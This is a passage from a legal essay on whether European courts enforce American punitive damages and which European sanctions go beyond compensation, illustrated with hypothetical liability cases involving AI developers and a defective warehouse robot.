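The review does not mention punitive damages or Article 26. The staff document's article-by-article analysis does not discuss punitive damages either, and the document raises public policy only in connection with human rights abuses by companies. This may be because cases involving punitive damages rarely reach European courts.

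The Commission did promise further work on cases where one wrong causes damage in many countries, which could matter more for AI than a special AI rule. A court has to determine the applicable law separately for each victim. If the Hamburg and Los Angeles visitors both sued the French developer in Paris over the same defect, one could receive $60,000 under German law and the other $240,000 under Californian law. Applying the law of the developer's home country to every claim would remove this difference. It would also remove the punitive damages if the developer were French, but if the developer were Californian, it would extend them to the victims in Germany, subject to Article 26. The Commission has not proposed such a rule.

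## Do European courts enforce foreign punitive judgments?

Suppose the Los Angeles visitor wins her $240,000 in California instead, $180,000 of it punitive, and has to collect it from the developer in France. European supreme courts have differed widely on whether to enforce such judgments. Germany's court enforced the compensation but refused the punitive part, while the Spanish and Italian courts each enforced an award of three times the loss. France's court said punitive damages were acceptable in principle but refused to enforce any of the judgment before it, including the compensation. These positions rest on a handful of cases, and many European countries have no decision on the question from their highest court.

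### Which rules apply

*The Enforcement of Foreign Decisions Concerning Punitive Damages* (Pozzo, Cannarsa and colleagues, 2018) compared six countries. At the time, no EU state had a treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments, so each applied its own law to American judgments. The Italian Supreme Court still did so in November 2025.

Before enforcing a foreign judgment, a French court checks that the dispute had a real connection with the foreign court, that the judgment respects French public policy and that the choice of court or law was not fraudulent. Under Dutch law, a foreign judgment has no force without a treaty, and the parties have to litigate again. In practice, Dutch judges recognise the judgment if the foreign court had an internationally accepted ground of jurisdiction, the proceedings were fair, and the result does not conflict with Dutch public policy or an earlier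 decision. In both countries, the dispute over punitive damages is about public policy.

Article 10 of the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention lets a court refuse a judgment "if, and to the extent that," it awards damages that do not compensate for actual loss, such as punitive damages. The court does not have to show that the award offends its public policy. An older Hague convention, on contracts in which the parties choose a court, contains the same rule. Berch, in *The Need for Enforcement of U.S. Punitive Damages Awards*, objects that even a European country whose own law goes beyond compensation could use this rule to refuse American awards. Both conventions require courts to consider how far the extra damages cover the cost of the lawsuit, which helps American claimants who have to pay their own lawyers.

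The 2019 convention binds the EU and, since July 2025, the United Kingdom. It therefore covers exemplary damages in new English cases, apart from excluded subjects such as defamation. The United States signed it in 2022 but had not ratified it by the time of the Italian decision in 2025. American ratification would give a German court a simpler ground for refusing to enforce punitive damages. It might change little in Italy or Spain, because Article 15 lets courts enforce a judgment under more generous national law.

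The Brussels I bis Regulation governs judgments from other EU countries. They are enforceable without prior approval, so a defendant who objects has to apply for refusal. Article 45 allows refusal if recognition would be manifestly contrary to public policy. The regulation does not mention punitive damages, so a French court would apply this public policy test to an award of exemplary damages from Ireland or Cyprus.

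### Germany enforces only the compensation

In the leading German case, an American court had ordered a man with German and American nationality to pay more than $700,000, including $400,000 in punitive damages, to a boy he had sexually abused. The man moved to Germany during the proceedings, and the boy asked the German courts to enforce the judgment. On 4 June 1992 the Federal Court of Justice enforced the compensation but not the punitive damages.

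The judges accepted that punitive damages can also deter, reward private enforcement and top up low compensation, but thought their main purpose was punishment. Since German law reserves punishment to the state, they concluded that German courts could not normally enforce a lump sum in punitive damages "of a not inconsiderable amount" (in translation).

That wording leaves a little room to enforce modest awards, and the court also allowed two larger exceptions. A punitive award is enforceable if it covers remaining losses that are hard to prove, or if it takes away the wrongdoer's profit. The foreign judgment has to show these sums separately. American juries usually announce a single punitive figure, so few claimants could use either exception.

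The size of the award also counted against it, since the punitive part exceeded the total compensation. Cedric Vanleenhove, who wrote on Belgium in the same article by Pozzo and colleagues, infers that the German court would accept at most one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation. This seems optimistic, because an award within that ratio would still be a punishment. But the Federal Court of Justice left the question open in a later case in 2000, and the Federal Constitutional Court has been less hostile, saying in 1994 that the aims of American punitive damages were at least partly compatible with German law.

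No German court had accepted a punitive award when André Janssen wrote in 2018, but he expects this position to come under pressure. Successful American claimants receive punitive damages in only about 1 to 5 per cent of cases, and he cites average awards of $38,000 to $52,000. He also thinks German lawyers fear that enforcing foreign punishments would bring punishment into German private law. The Los Angeles visitor would therefore probably recover only her $60,000 in Germany.

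### Spain enforces treble damages

In 2001 the Spanish Supreme Court enforced a judgment that Miller Import Corp. had won in Houston against a Spanish company, Alabastres Alfredo, for infringing Miller's intellectual property. The American court had awarded treble damages, or three times the claimant's loss, so two-thirds of the money was not compensation.

The Spanish judges conceded that the award was markedly punitive. But they noted that Spanish law also used private-law sanctions to coerce people, and that it was not always easy to separate a sanction from compensation for moral harm. They also reasoned that criminal law should intervene as little as possible, and that a private remedy that performs some of its functions fits that principle. The German court had also recognized that punitive damages overlap with criminal law, but it treated the overlap as a reason against enforcement.

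Several features of the case made enforcement easier. A statute set the extra damages, the infringement was intentional and serious, and countries everywhere protect intellectual property. The judges also considered how closely the dispute was connected with Spain and whether the award was proportionate. A jury's punitive award over a dangerous robot would share some of these features, but no statute would fix its amount.

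The decision did not change what Spanish courts award in their own cases. Natalia Alvarez Lata, writing on Spain, treats its remarks on public policy as incidental and notes that the same court has continued to reject punitive damages under Spanish law. A country's courts can therefore enforce foreign punitive damages that they have no power to award themselves.

### France accepts the principle and refuses the judgment

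The French case began with a yacht. In July 1999 an American couple ordered a catamaran from Fountaine Pajot, a builder near La Rochelle, for $826,009 including equipment and delivery. A storm damaged it in the harbour that December. According to the couple, the builder repaired it badly and delivered it without telling them. They sued in California, and in February 2003 the court there awarded them:

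- $1,391,650 to restore the boat
- $402,084 for their lawyers
- $1,460,000 in punitive damages

The Californian judge wanted a sum that would deter the company without ruining it, and chose about 20 per cent of its equity. The couple then spent seven years in the French courts.

The Cour d'appel de Poitiers' *Arrêt du 26 février 2009* (2009) refused enforcement. The judges objected to a punishment on top of full compensation, and to its amount, which was far higher than both the price of the boat and the compensation. They also held that damages in French law cannot depend on the defendant's wealth. The couple argued that the builder must have known about the risk, because its insurance policy expressly excluded American punitive damages. The judges agreed that it knew, but said it had never accepted such a penalty in the contract.

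In *Arrêt n° 1090 FS-PBRI* (1 December 2010), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, corrected the first part of this reasoning. It held that punitive damages are not in themselves contrary to public policy, but become so when the amount is disproportionate to the harm and to the defendant's breach of contract. It still upheld the refusal to enforce the award, because the appeal court had been entitled to find the amount manifestly disproportionate.

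The figures make the result hard to defend. Cuniberti (2010), in *French Supreme Court Rules on Punitive Damages*, points out that the punitive award exceeded the repair costs by only about $70,000. The Poitiers court had also included legal fees in the compensation, which brings the total to $1,793,734, more than the punitive damages. The Cour de cassation also wrote that the couple had received a refund of the purchase price, although its own breakdown of the award contains no refund.

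François-Xavier Licari suggested that the announced principle was an illusion (*trompe-l'œil*). Conflict of Laws' *Punitive Damages and French Ordre Public* gives the English title of his article as "The Difficulty to Enforce US Punitive Damages Award in France". If a ratio of about one to one is manifestly disproportionate, the principle will help few claimants. However, the court approved one lower court's assessment and did not set a maximum, so another French court could accept a higher ratio for worse conduct.

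The couple lost their repair costs as well. Béligh Elbalti, in a reply to Cuniberti, thought this was probably because nobody had asked for partial enforcement. French law permits it, but French courts rule only on what the parties request. The Los Angeles visitor should therefore ask for her $60,000 separately, in case the court refuses the full $240,000.

The couple had also argued that the hidden damage put their lives and their children's lives at obvious risk. The Cour de cassation did not discuss this argument. It compared the punitive damages with the harm the couple had suffered and with the breach of contract, but not with the harm that could have happened at sea. A claimant whose award reflected a narrowly avoided disaster would have to persuade a French court to compare the award with the potential harm as well.

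### Italy changes its mind

Italy used to be stricter than Germany. In one case, a fifteen-year-old boy died in Alabama after a car hit his motorcycle and his helmet buckle failed. An Alabama court ordered the Italian manufacturer, Fimez, to pay his mother $1 million, without specifying how much of this was compensation. The Venice Court of Appeal treated the award as punitive, and in 2007 Italy's Supreme Court refused to enforce any of it, saying that punishment was alien to civil damages.

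In 2012 Italy's Court of Cassation refused to enforce a Massachusetts judgment awarding $8 million to a worker injured in an accident at an Italian company's subsidiary. The judgment did not mention punitive damages, which Massachusetts generally allows only when a statute provides for them. The Italian judges suspected that the award was punitive because the American court had not explained how it reached the figure. An American claimant who might need to collect in Europe should therefore ask for a judgment that lists each type of damages.

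Italy's position changed on 5 July 2017, in another case about a helmet. A motocross rider had suffered severe brain injuries in a crash in the United States. The American seller, NOSA, settled with him for $1 million, and a Florida court ordered the Italian manufacturer, AXO, to reimburse NOSA. AXO argued in the Italian courts that the settlement also covered the rider's claim for punitive damages. The Joint Sections of the Supreme Court, a larger panel for important questions, found that the sum did not include any. That was enough to reject the appeal, but the judges used a procedural power to also decide whether Italian courts could enforce foreign punitive judgments.

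Italy's Court of Cassation held that punitive damages are not "ontologically incompatible" with Italian law, because several Italian statutes already use civil liability to punish and deter. It set conditions for enforcement, drawn partly from the constitutional rule that only the law can impose a payment on someone. The foreign law has to specify when courts may award punitive damages and set some limit on the amount. The award must also be proportionate to the compensation and to the defendant's conduct.

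In 2023, Italy's Supreme Court applied these conditions to a judgment from another EU country. A Danish court had ordered Solesi, an Italian company, to pay €1.9 million to two Danish trade unions for underpaying workers on a building site. The penalty, called a *bod*, was the money Solesi had saved plus an amount to deter others. A court in Syracuse refused to recognise it, saying that Danish law defined neither the offence nor the minimum and maximum penalty clearly enough. The Supreme Court disagreed because a Danish statute authorised the penalty and the Danish labour court's consistent practice made its size predictable.

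Biagioni (2023), in *Recognition of a Danish Monetary Penalty in Employment Matters and Public Policy*, accepts this result but not all of the reasoning. The Supreme Court had described most of the penalty as compensation, although the unions had not lost the unpaid wages and the workers apparently did not receive the money. He also thinks the judges should have asked the Court of Justice how far public policy can restrict punitive awards under Brussels I bis, instead of using tests designed for American judgments.

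### Twelve million dollars on top of six

The first large American award to pass the Italian tests came from a dispute over a film business. After insolvency proceedings in California, Cecchi Gori Pictures and Cecchi Gori USA sued two Italians for fraudulently transferring company assets. In February 2020 a Californian court awarded the companies more than $21 million, made up of $6 million for the missing assets, $12 million in punitive damages and nearly $3 million in interest. An Italian company, J-Invest, acquired the claim and sought to enforce it in Italy.

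On 30 November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed enforcement of the whole sum (judgment No. 31244). The $12 million came from section 496(c) of the California Penal Code, which lets the victim of certain property offences sue for three times the actual damage. Anyone who read the section could see which conduct it covered and, knowing the loss, calculate exactly what they might have to pay.

The defendants argued that the amount was disproportionate. The judges replied that the Californian legislature had already considered proportionality when it chose to treble the damages. Benini criticises this answer in *The Italian Supreme Court on the Recognition of Foreign Judgments*, arguing that if proportionality belongs to Italian public policy, Italian judges should apply an Italian standard to it. They should have asked whether a punitive award of twice the compensation was acceptable in Italy,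 and whether it fit what these defendants had done.

Her criticism is convincing. If a legislature's advance consideration were enough to make a multiplier proportionate, every multiplier fixed by statute would pass the proportionality test, even one that multiplied damages by 20.

### Would the robot award pass?

Only the Italian court has set out a full list of conditions, but the Spanish and French decisions use some of the same ones. A claimant who wants to enforce a punitive award in these countries should be able to show that:

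- a legal rule, preferably a statute, identified in advance the conduct that courts may punish
- the defendant could foresee the amount, or at least its upper limit
- the award is proportionate to the loss
- the award is proportionate to the seriousness of the conduct

Suppose the visitor takes her Californian judgment to Italy. She can probably meet the first condition, because section 3294 of the California Civil Code allows punitive damages only for oppression, fraud or malice. Selling a robot with an emergency stop that the company knew was unreliable could count as one of these.

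Foreseeability is harder to establish because section 3294 sets no maximum. In 2017 the Joint Sections noted with approval that the US Supreme Court now rejects grossly excessive awards, which suggests that the American constitutional limit might be enough. But a company can predict its liability far less precisely from that limit than from a rule that trebles the loss. The Danish penalty had no fixed maximum either, but it came from a specialised court with published guidelines, whereas an American jury decides only one case. An award from a state with a statutory cap would be more likely to meet the foreseeability requirement.

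The highest ratio of punitive damages to compensation that European courts will accept is unknown. Spain and Italy have enforced punitive sums of twice the compensation, while France has refused one about equal to it. The visitor's award is three times her compensation, which is well within the American limit but a higher ratio than any these supreme courts have enforced. The previous section suggested that a French judge who applied Californian law directly would have good reason to allow $180,000, but the refusal in *Fountaine Pajot* makes that less certain.

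These ratios also conflict with the American practice of considering the defendant's wealth. The judge in the yacht case chose 20 per cent of the builder's equity because a smaller sum might not have deterred the builder. For an AI company with $10 billion in equity, the same percentage would be $2 billion, more than 33,000 times the visitor's $60,000 loss. An American court would have to reduce that award well before anyone tried to enforce it in Europe. But an award that European judges considered proportionate to the loss would barely affect the company's finances.

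A European court also needs to know how badly the defendant behaved, but juries do not give reasons. Benini would let the court infer the facts from the foreign judgment but not from new allegations, which could turn enforcement into an appeal. The Cour d'appel de Poitiers was more flexible and accepted a transcript of the Californian hearing in place of written reasons. A good record of the evidence about the defendant's conduct would therefore help a claimant enforce the judgment.

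### Reducing an excessive award

If a French court finds $180,000 excessive, it could refuse the whole judgment, as in *Fountaine Pajot*, and the visitor would receive nothing. It could enforce only the compensation, and she would receive $60,000. Or it could reduce the punitive part to an acceptable amount, perhaps $60,000, and she would receive $120,000.

The Court of Justice has endorsed a reduction of this kind, but in a case about the press. In 2006 *Le Monde* published an article linking Real Madrid to a doctor at the centre of a doping investigation. The Spanish media reported it widely. The club and a member of its medical team claimed that the article had damaged their reputation (Marchadier 2024, *CJEU Clarifies the Influence of Fundamental Rights*). Spanish courts ordered the newspaper and its journalist to pay €300,000 to the club and €30,000 to the medical team member (MediaLaws,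 *Real Madrid Club de Fútbol*). French courts refused to enforce the awards because such large sums could deter journalists from reporting.

On 4 October 2024 the Court of Justice held that a court must refuse to enforce a damages award if enforcement would manifestly breach the freedom of the press, but only for the part of the award that is manifestly disproportionate. If a French judge thought press freedom allowed at most €100,000, the club could enforce €100,000 of its €300,000 award.

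It is uncertain how far this ruling extends to punitive damages. The Spanish awards were formally compensation for damage to reputation, and the case arose under the predecessor of Brussels I bis (FRA, *CJEU Case C-633/22 / Judgment*, 2024). Peterka Partners' *Decision of the CJEU in the Case C-633/22* suggests that the principles could apply to other damages that look excessive and therefore punitive. But a company that sells a dangerous robot is not exercising a freedom comparable to press freedom. The ruling also does not bind a French court that applies French law to an American judgment, although the court could choose to follow it.

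Reducing the award also seems to conflict with the ban on reviewing the merits. A judge who replaces $180,000 with $60,000 has decided what the Californian jury should have awarded. Benini therefore thinks that a court should enforce the punitive part in full or not at all, and should enforce the compensation whenever it can be separated. She finds support in Articles 9 and 10 of the 2019 Hague convention, which allow a court to divide a judgment into compensation and the rest but do not mention reducing either part. Verfassungsblog's *Fundamental Rights Score a Goal* (2024) similarly observes that the *Real Madrid* ruling lets national courts review the substance of foreign judgments despite the principle of mutual trust between EU countries.

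However, refusing the whole $180,000 because part of it is excessive interferes more with the Californian judgment than refusing only the excess, and the judge has to assess proportionality either way. If courts reduce excessive awards instead of refusing them entirely, claimants also have less reason to fear asking for the full amount, and defendants gain less by showing that an award is slightly too high. The main difficulty with reduction is that no European court has explained how to calculate the acceptable amount.

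### Assets in the United States

Even if European courts would refuse to enforce an American punitive award, a claimant can collect it in full without going to them if the defendant has enough assets in the United States. Berch gives the example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which led to one of the largest punitive awards in American history. Exxon had enough assets in the United States to cover the judgment and interest.

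Most frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have their headquarters and much of their property in the United States. If one of them loses a punitive damages case in California, the claimant can pursue its American bank accounts and data centres, so it does not matter whether a German court would refuse to enforce the judgment on public policy grounds. The same applies to a European victim who was able to sue in America.

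A European court's refusal to enforce an American punitive judgment mainly protects European developers with few American assets, and even they cannot rely on it fully. The builder in *Fountaine Pajot* made about 20 per cent of its sales in North America, according to its insurer. A Paris developer with a similar share of American customers could refuse to pay a Californian judgment, but the claimant could try to seize what those customers owe the developer. To avoid this, the developer might have to leave the American market or sell through a separate firm that is not liable for the judgment.

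A claimant may also be able to choose which part of the award to collect in America. Suppose the robot's developer owes the visitor $240,000 and has $200,000 in California and the rest of its money in Germany. If she counts the $200,000 toward compensation first, the remaining $40,000 is punitive and a German court will refuse to enforce it. If she counts it toward the punitive damages first, the remaining $40,000 is compensation, which a German court should enforce, and she collects the full award. Berch raises this possibility as an open question. A German court might well object that the visitor had already received more than her full loss.

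## Which European sanctions already go beyond compensation?

The Spanish and Italian supreme courts were willing to enforce foreign punitive damages partly because their own civil law already contained sanctions that punish or deter. Other European countries have such sanctions, and in 2025 France adopted one that covers almost every kind of business. But these are exceptions, and EU law rules out anything beyond compensation in some fields, including competition and data protection.

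### The French civil penalty of 2025

Article 1254 of the French Civil Code lets a court order a business to pay a civil penalty as well as compensation. The article comes from the Journal officiel's *LOI n° 2025-391 du 30 avril 2025* (2025), a law that mainly adapts French rules to EU directives. The court must first find that the business broke a legal or contractual duty connected with its professional activity. It can then impose the penalty if:

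- the business deliberately committed a fault to obtain an undue gain or saving
- the breach harmed several people or companies in a similar situation
- the public prosecutor requests the penalty, or the government does so in an administrative court

The penalty must be proportionate to the seriousness of the fault and to the profit the business made from it. It cannot exceed five times that profit for a company, or twice that profit for an individual. The judge must give specific reasons for imposing it. The money goes to a fund that finances group actions, lawsuits that an association brings on behalf of many victims. Nobody can insure against the penalty.

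Victims cannot request the penalty themselves. The Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire du 1 août 2025* (2025) states that judges can send the case to the prosecutor, who may then join it, and that the penalty is available in individual lawsuits as well as group actions. One injured person's claim could therefore lead to a penalty, as long as the same breach also harmed others.

Laurence Vichnievsky and Philippe Gosselin, the deputies who first proposed the penalty in this form, wanted to stop companies from profiting from wrongdoing even when they lose in court. Suppose a company overcharges a million customers by €5 each. If only 20,000 of them join a group action, the company repays €100,000 and keeps €4.9 million. A penalty of up to €25 million could make the overcharging unprofitable. Their bill went to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, which also advises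 parliament on bills. By then, France had seen only 32 group actions since 2014, six of them successful.

### The Conseil d'État's reservations

The Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative au régime juridique des actions* (2023) accepted that the bill's penalty was not punitive damages, because the victim would not receive it. But the Conseil regarded the penalty as a punishment under constitutional and human rights law. It therefore had to be necessary, proportionate and clearly defined, and the Conseil doubted that the bill met these requirements.

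They first objected that the bill allowed the penalty only in group actions, so whether the same misconduct was penalized would depend on which procedure the victims chose. They also thought the bill described the forbidden conduct too generally, since a business's legal and contractual duties vary widely with what it does.

The judges also worried about double punishment. French law had allowed both courts and regulators to punish the same conduct only in defined fields such as tax and competition. Even then, the total penalty could not exceed the highest single maximum, and the two sets of proceedings had to differ in the facts they punished, the interests they protected or the nature of the sanction. The bill would have allowed double punishment in every field, including by criminal and civil courts. The judges expressed "strong reservations" (in translation) and added that nobody had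 studied the penalty's likely effects.

The National Assembly's law committee rewrote the provision in response. According to *Rapport sur la proposition de loi relative au régime juridique des actions* (Vichnievsky and Gosselin, 2023), the committee moved the penalty into the Civil Code so that it would apply in every type of lawsuit, and required harm to several people. It also removed the victim's right to request the penalty, so that only the prosecutor or the government could request it. The two deputies expected courts to use the penalty rarely. They also addressed the provision's clarity, pointing out that the Constitutional Council had recently accepted an equally broad phrase, a "manifestly disproportionate" advantage, in a case brought by Amazon.

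The Sénat's *Régime juridique des actions de groupe* (2024) records that the upper house's law committee deleted the penalty from the bill, called its constitutionality more than doubtful and noted that the EU directive on representative actions did not require it. The bill never became law, but the government drafted another to implement the directive, and the version parliament adopted in April 2025 included the penalty again.

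The final text fully resolves the equality objection and partly resolves the double punishment objection. If a company also receives a criminal or administrative fine for the same facts, the total cannot exceed the higher of the two legal maximums. The article does not otherwise require the two proceedings to differ. It also still covers a breach of any professional duty, so a defendant could plausibly argue that it is too vague, but might well lose given the Constitutional Council's 2011 decision on "significant imbalance".

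The Constitutional Council has not settled whether the penalty is constitutional. Gide's *New French Legal Framework for Class Actions* (2025) reports that the members of parliament who challenged the 2025 law objected only to a provision on protected species, not to the group action rules. A company facing the penalty can still request constitutional review during its own case.

It is unclear whether any court has yet imposed the penalty. The first cases would be slow to arrive, because the article applies only when the event that caused the harm happened after the law was published on 2 May 2025. In August 2025 the Ministère de la Justice told courts that they could already order the penalty, but that the state could not collect it until further legislation created the fund.

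### A developer that knowingly skips a safety test

Suppose a frontier developer in Paris skips a safety evaluation that the AI Act requires, even though its engineers have warned managers in writing that this would be illegal. Skipping it saves the company €2 million. The model later runs as an automated agent and deletes the records of thirty small French businesses, each of which loses €20,000.

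The businesses can recover €600,000 in total if they prove fault. As companies, they cannot use the new Product Liability Directive, but they count as victims under Article 1254. If the developer paid only compensation, it would still be €1.4 million better off than if it had run the evaluation.

If the court treats the saving as profit, the penalty could reach €10 million. The developer would then lose money on average by skipping the test if it had more than a 14 per cent chance of paying the maximum. If no victim claimed compensation, that chance would have to exceed 20 per cent, because the maximum is five times the profit. The penalty could therefore work well against misconduct that is often discovered, but less well against a risk that rarely causes harm.

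The meaning of "profit" could matter more than the multiplier. Article 1254 mentions savings in defining the fault, but only profit in setting the maximum penalty. A French court would probably count savings as profit, since otherwise it could find a company at fault for saving money but be unable to penalize it. It is less clear whether profit includes sales. If skipping the evaluation let the developer release its model two months earlier and earn another €50 million, counting those sales would raise the maximum from €10 million to €260 million. The developer would argue that it made no profit because it spends more than it earns.

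The original bill avoided this problem by allowing a penalty of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual turnover in France. A developer with French sales of €1 billion could have faced a penalty of €50 million, however little it had saved.

The prosecutor also has to prove that the fault was deliberate, and French law defines this in two ways. The title of the new chapter uses the term *faute dolosive*. In contract law, since a 1969 decision, this has meant a deliberate refusal to perform one's obligations, even without any wish to cause harm. The Paris developer would meet that definition, because it knew about the evaluation and chose not to run it. In insurance law, the same term means a deliberate act by someone who knows that damage will inevitably follow. Hardly any AI developer would meet this second definition, because a developer would normally think an accident unlikely. The wording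 of Article 1254 fits the contract law definition better, since it requires a deliberate fault and does not mention awareness of the damage.

If the developer had instead run the evaluation carelessly and missed the problem, it would owe the same €600,000 but no penalty, even if the model had harmed thousands of businesses. The same goes for a developer that sincerely misunderstood what the AI Act required.

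A difficult case is a developer that cuts its safety budget to save money without knowing about any particular defect. The cut is deliberate, but it is a deliberate fault only if the developer knew that the remaining budget was too small to meet its legal duties. Companies could respond by not asking their lawyers or engineers whether the budget is sufficient.

The requirement of several victims is a bigger problem for near-miss cases. If someone had stopped the agent after it deleted only one company's records, the court could not impose any penalty, even if the fault was deliberate and the agent could have harmed many more people.

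American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines and penalties, so the French state would have to collect from an American developer's assets in Europe. Most large developers have assets there, but a small one might not, and could then avoid paying.

### Other civil fines and profit-based awards

Before 2025, French civil courts could already impose fines that were narrower in scope. Vichnievsky and Gosselin mention one of up to €10,000 for abusive litigation. For companies that mistreat their trading partners, the economy minister or the prosecutor can request a fine of up to €5 million, three times the undue advantage or 5 per cent of French turnover, whichever is highest. Unlike a fine under Article 1254, this one can therefore exceed the profit many times over.

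Belgium's new rules on non-contractual liability, Book 6 of the Civil Code, took effect in January 2025. If someone deliberately violates another person's personality rights, honour or reputation to make a profit, the court can award the victim all or part of the net profit on top of ordinary damages. Suppose an actor would have charged €20,000 for a recording, but a company clones her voice without permission and makes a net profit of €500,000. Compensating her for the missed fee would leave the company with most of that profit. Under Book 6, the court could award her up to €500,000 more.

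The Belgian rule is unlikely to apply to the warehouse robot, because a manufacturer that sells an unreliable product does not normally intend to injure anyone. The rule also deters less than the French penalty could. A company that loses only its profit, and only when caught, still expects to gain from the wrong unless it also has to pay substantial compensation.

Dutch law has an older and broader rule for torts in general, which lets a court estimate the claimant's damage by the wrongdoer's profit. The Dutch Supreme Court treats this as a method of assessing loss, not as a punishment. The claimant must therefore have suffered some damage, and if the profit clearly exceeds that damage, the court may award only part of the profit.

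### Double licence fees in *Oławska*

A cable television company in the Polish town of Oława kept showing films after its licence ended. Polish law let copyright holders claim a multiple of the normal licence fee without proving their loss, and a film-makers' association demanded three times the fee. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the triple rate while the case was under way, which left the double rate. The Polish Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether that rate was compatible with the EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights.

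In January 2017 the Court of Justice held that EU law allows Poland to let copyright holders claim twice the appropriate licence fee from infringers (C-367/15). According to a recital in the directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, the EU did not intend to oblige countries to provide for punitive damages. The cable company being sued read this as a prohibition, but the court held that countries may still give rights holders more protection than the directive requires.

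The judges also doubted that twice the fee was punitive. Someone who pays only the normal fee after being caught pays no more than an honest customer, while the copyright holder may have spent money finding the infringement and lost interest on the fee. If the fee was €10,000, an award of €20,000 might only cover the fee and these losses. The judges accepted that doubling could exceed the real loss so clearly and substantially that a claim for it would be an abuse of rights. They did not decide whether the directive allows openly punitive damages.

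*Oławska* therefore supports fixed multiples more than it supports punishment. The reasoning works because copyright holders often cannot prove their losses in detail. Courts assess the cost of injuries every day, so three times the cost of a crushed hand would be much harder to describe as a rough estimate of the victim's real loss.

### Daily penalties for disobeying a court order

Courts in many European countries can order a defendant to do something and make it pay for each day it does not comply. French lawyers call this an *astreinte*. If a court orders a robot manufacturer to repair its emergency stops and sets a penalty of €100,000 a day, a delay of thirty days can cost €3 million. The court sets the final amount afterwards, based on the manufacturer's conduct and the difficulties it had. Since 2022 the Cour de cassation has also required the amount to be reasonably related to the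 stakes of the dispute.

The penalty for disobeying a court order is separate from damages, and in France, Belgium and the Netherlands it normally goes to the claimant, who can therefore receive millions of euros without having lost anything. Under Bydlinski's test, this windfall is unjustified, but continental lawyers rarely object to it. One reason is that the defendant knows the daily rate in advance and can avoid the penalty by obeying. In Germany, such fines go to the state, so the claimant receives no windfall. In *Realchemie* (2011), the Court of Justice nevertheless treated a German fine of this kind as a civil matter, which allowed courts in other EU countries to enforce it.

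For dangerous AI systems, the daily penalty has an advantage over the other sanctions in this section because a court can impose it before anyone is injured. The 2025 French law makes this easier, since an association that sues to stop a breach does not have to prove that anyone has suffered harm, or show intent or carelessness by the defendant. The prosecutor can also bring such a claim. While the case is pending, a judge can order provisional measures to prevent imminent damage. Under the Journal officiel text, any daily penalty in these cases goes to the same fund as the civil penalty, so the association has no financial reason to prolong the dispute.

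An association that learned about the Paris developer's missing evaluation could therefore ask a court to order the evaluation before the agent deleted anything. That would be more useful than a penalty afterwards. But the association has to know about the breach, and a daily penalty can only enforce precautions that the law already requires.

### Where EU law stops at compensation

The clearest prohibition of punitive damages is Article 3(3) of the Antitrust Damages Directive (2014/104), which bans overcompensation. Before the directive, *Manfredi* (2006) required national courts that awarded exemplary damages in comparable domestic cases to make them available for breaches of EU competition law too. In 2012, a British tribunal awarded £60,000 in exemplary damages against Cardiff's municipal bus company, which had run loss-making services to exclude a small rival. National parliaments now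 cannot introduce treble damages for cartel victims in claims under the directive.

The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 is less strict, stating only in a recital that countries should avoid punitive damages to prevent misuse of collective lawsuits. France implemented the directive and introduced Article 1254 in the same law. The article's penalty carries less risk of misuse because neither the victims nor the association can request or receive it.

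In *Arjona Camacho* (2015, C-407/14), a Spanish security guard lost her job at a juvenile detention centre because of her sex. The Spanish judge thought €3,000 would fully compensate her but might not deter her employer. Spanish law did not provide for punitive damages, so the judge asked whether the EU's equal treatment directive required them.

The Court of Justice held that the directive's rule on damages did not require punitive damages. Full compensation was enough, even though compensation had to be dissuasive. Another article of the directive allowed countries to punish discrimination by making the employer pay punitive damages to the victim, but did not oblige them to. Since Spain had not used this option, the judge could not award punitive damages on her own authority. The decision left the choice to national legislatures, although it is often cited against punitive damages.

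Data protection claims leave less room for damages beyond compensation. In *Österreichische Post* (2023, C-300/21), the Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to predict people's political preferences. One man was offended at being linked to a particular party and claimed €1,000. The Court of Justice held that a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not entitle anyone to damages without actual harm, although the harm need not be serious. It also held that full compensation under the regulation does not require punitive damages.

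Later that year the judges went further, in a case about a German medical service that had assessed its own employee's fitness for work (C-667/21). They held that damages under the GDPR serve only to compensate, so they cannot exceed the full loss or increase with the seriousness of the breach. If the harm is the same, a company that leaks someone's medical records deliberately therefore owes the person no more than one that leaks them by mistake. The judges contrasted these damages with the regulation's administrative fines, which do punish and can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

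### Why some sanctions are acceptable

The most consistent difference between the accepted and rejected sanctions is that a legislature authorised the accepted ones. The Spanish judge in *Arjona Camacho* had no statute to rely on, whereas the Polish judges did. A statute answers the objection that courts should not invent punishments, but courts still cannot award more than compensation where EU law forbids it.

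Most accepted sanctions are also based on a figure that the defendant can work out, whether its own profit, the normal licence fee or the number of days it disobeyed an order. The Italian Supreme Court similarly requires the amount to be foreseeable. A jury's punitive award for reckless conduct is not based on any comparable figure.

These sanctions often go to a public recipient, but the Belgian profit award, the Polish licence fee and the French daily penalty can all go to the claimant. In the first two cases, the money has some connection with the claimant because the wrongdoer earned it by using her property. The French civil penalty has no such connection with any particular victim, so paying it to a fund was easier to defend.

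EU law also seems less willing to allow extra damages where a regulator already imposes heavy fines. Competition authorities can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, and data protection authorities have similar powers, while copyright holders mostly have to enforce their rights themselves. This inference rests on a few examples, and the Court of Justice has not announced such a rule. If it is right, the fines in the AI Act make the EU less likely to add punitive damages for AI.

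None of these sanctions depends on harm that could have happened but did not. Article 1254 comes closest, because a judge weighing the seriousness of the fault could consider that the developer had risked a disaster. But the maximum would still be five times the profit, whether the disaster would have cost €10 million or €100 billion.

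## Why might damages fail to deter a rare AI catastrophe?

Larger damages awards cannot solve the problem of a developer that causes a catastrophe and goes bankrupt, because the developer could not pay them. Economists have a well-developed argument for punitive damages, but it addresses a different problem, that of wrongdoers who escape liability.

### How liability affects spending on safety

Suppose one in every 1,000 warehouse robots will crush somebody's hand because its emergency stop fails, and each injury costs $60,000. The expected harm, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, is $60 per robot. A manufacturer that has to pay for every injury will fit a switch that prevents these accidents if it costs $40, because this saves $20 per robot, but not if it costs $80. These choices are also best for society, since an $80 switch costs more than the harm it prevents.

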